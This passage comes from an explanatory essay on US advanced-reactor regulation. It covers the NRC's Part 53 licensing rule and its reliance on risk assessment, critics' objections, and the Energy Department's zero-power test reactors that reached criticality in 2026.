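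The order also said that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, outside experts who review the NRC's work, should do only what the law requires and concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues. New types of reactor should qualify. But Ord and colleagues recommend that a team of critics look for flaws in any important risk assessment, and a smaller committee would have less time to do that.

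Congress had already asked for a new licensing rule in 2019 because the NRC had largely tailored the existing rules to large water-cooled reactors, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains. The resulting rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. Most people call it Part 53, after its place in the federal regulations. It is optional, so companies can still apply under the older rules.

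Part 53 relies much more on calculation. K&L Gates explains that probabilistic risk assessment mostly complements other requirements under the older rules, but under Part 53 it is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies and security. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, partly because core damage frequency doesn't suit every design. The NRC notes that "core damage" may have no clear meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already molten. Owners won't have to show continuously that they are meeting the targets, which would be impossible for a target such as one accident per million reactor-years.

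Supporters say the old process was too slow. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* argues that it brought only two reactors into operation in nearly forty years. That count can't include every reactor that started in the period, since Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee began operating in 2016 under a construction permit from the 1970s. High building costs and weak demand for electricity also discouraged companies from applying. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling the rule "a historic milestone".

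Supporters also argue, with good reason, that rules written for water-cooled reactors can make the designer of a gas-cooled one spend money on hazards the plant doesn't have, while barely covering its real ones. A thorough risk assessment should direct attention to the hazards of the specific design.

Critics worry about how much depends on that assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that the requirements for risk measures were too vague and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can validate a risk assessment by comparing it directly with data, or be sure that it covers every possible accident. The NRC agreed in part. It replied that engineering judgement will remain important and that Part 53 doesn't rely entirely on such assessments, because applicants must also analyse a set of specified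 accidents by more traditional methods.

The NRC's treatment of aircraft crashes shows how replacing a fixed requirement with calculation can leave more to the applicant's analysis. Since 2009, the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner. A draft of Part 53 contained a similar requirement, but the agency removed it after industry objected. The agency argued that better airport security and stronger cockpit doors had made attacks with hijacked airliners much less likely, and that Part 53 applicants would already have to study a wide range of accidents, so a separate assessment was no longer worth the cost. That may be right, but the 2009 requirement didn't depend on anyone estimating how often a hijacker would attack a reactor.

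### The Energy Department's test reactors

Another of the 2025 orders led to a faster route for test reactors. The Department of Energy (2026) had to authorize three advanced reactors outside the NRC's licensing process, with the goal of having each reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. Four did so:

- Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at Idaho National Laboratory, in June
- Valar Atomics' Ward 250, also in June, which had travelled to Utah by military aircraft, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026)
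- Deployable Energy's Unity, by 1 July
- Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X, at Idaho National Laboratory, on 4 July, which Patel (2026), in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, describes as the fourth reactor to meet the deadline

The speed is impressive, and building real reactors gives engineers information they couldn't get from a computer model. They can check whether the chain reaction starts with the amount of fuel they predicted and whether the control rods have the expected effect.

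The Department of Energy describes the tests of the Aalo-X, the Mark-0 and the Ward 250 as "zero-power" demonstrations. In such a test, the reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat. If a reactor has been running at 100 watts, its decay heat just after shutdown is about 7 watts, less than an ordinary light bulb gives off. The test therefore can't show whether the fuel would survive a loss of cooling at high power, which the tests at EBR-II and the HTR-PM did show.

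The strongest criticism concerns the rules governing the tests. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), the physicist Edwin Lyman responds to a National Public Radio report that the department had secretly rewritten its safety and security directives for these reactors. The group says the department cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much to the companies' discretion. Lyman calls the programme "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities". The immediate danger is small because a zero-power reactor contains little radioactive material. The concern is greater for later full-power versions, and for any flaw that detailed rules would have caught.

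Companies that want to sell electricity from these designs will still need an NRC licence, but the department's approval may count towards it. In April 2026, the NRC proposed a faster review for designs that the Energy Department or the military has already authorized and tested. K&L Gates reports that applicants would have to show how the earlier authorization satisfies the NRC's rules and account for any changes to the design, the site or the safety assumptions. Supporters say this avoids duplicate work. Lyman's group objects that the NRC has agreed to limit its own reviews severely. Much depends on whether the NRC gives credit only for what a test has shown. A zero-power test, for example, provides good evidence about the chain reaction but doesn't test cooling.

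The NRC is also still working out how to judge the calculations that Part 53 depends on. In 2022, it issued a trial guide for deciding whether a risk assessment of a reactor that isn't cooled by water is good enough to use. The two-year trial ended in May 2024, but the NRC reissued the guide for another trial in August 2026 because it wants to settle the remaining technical questions by using the guide on actual applications.
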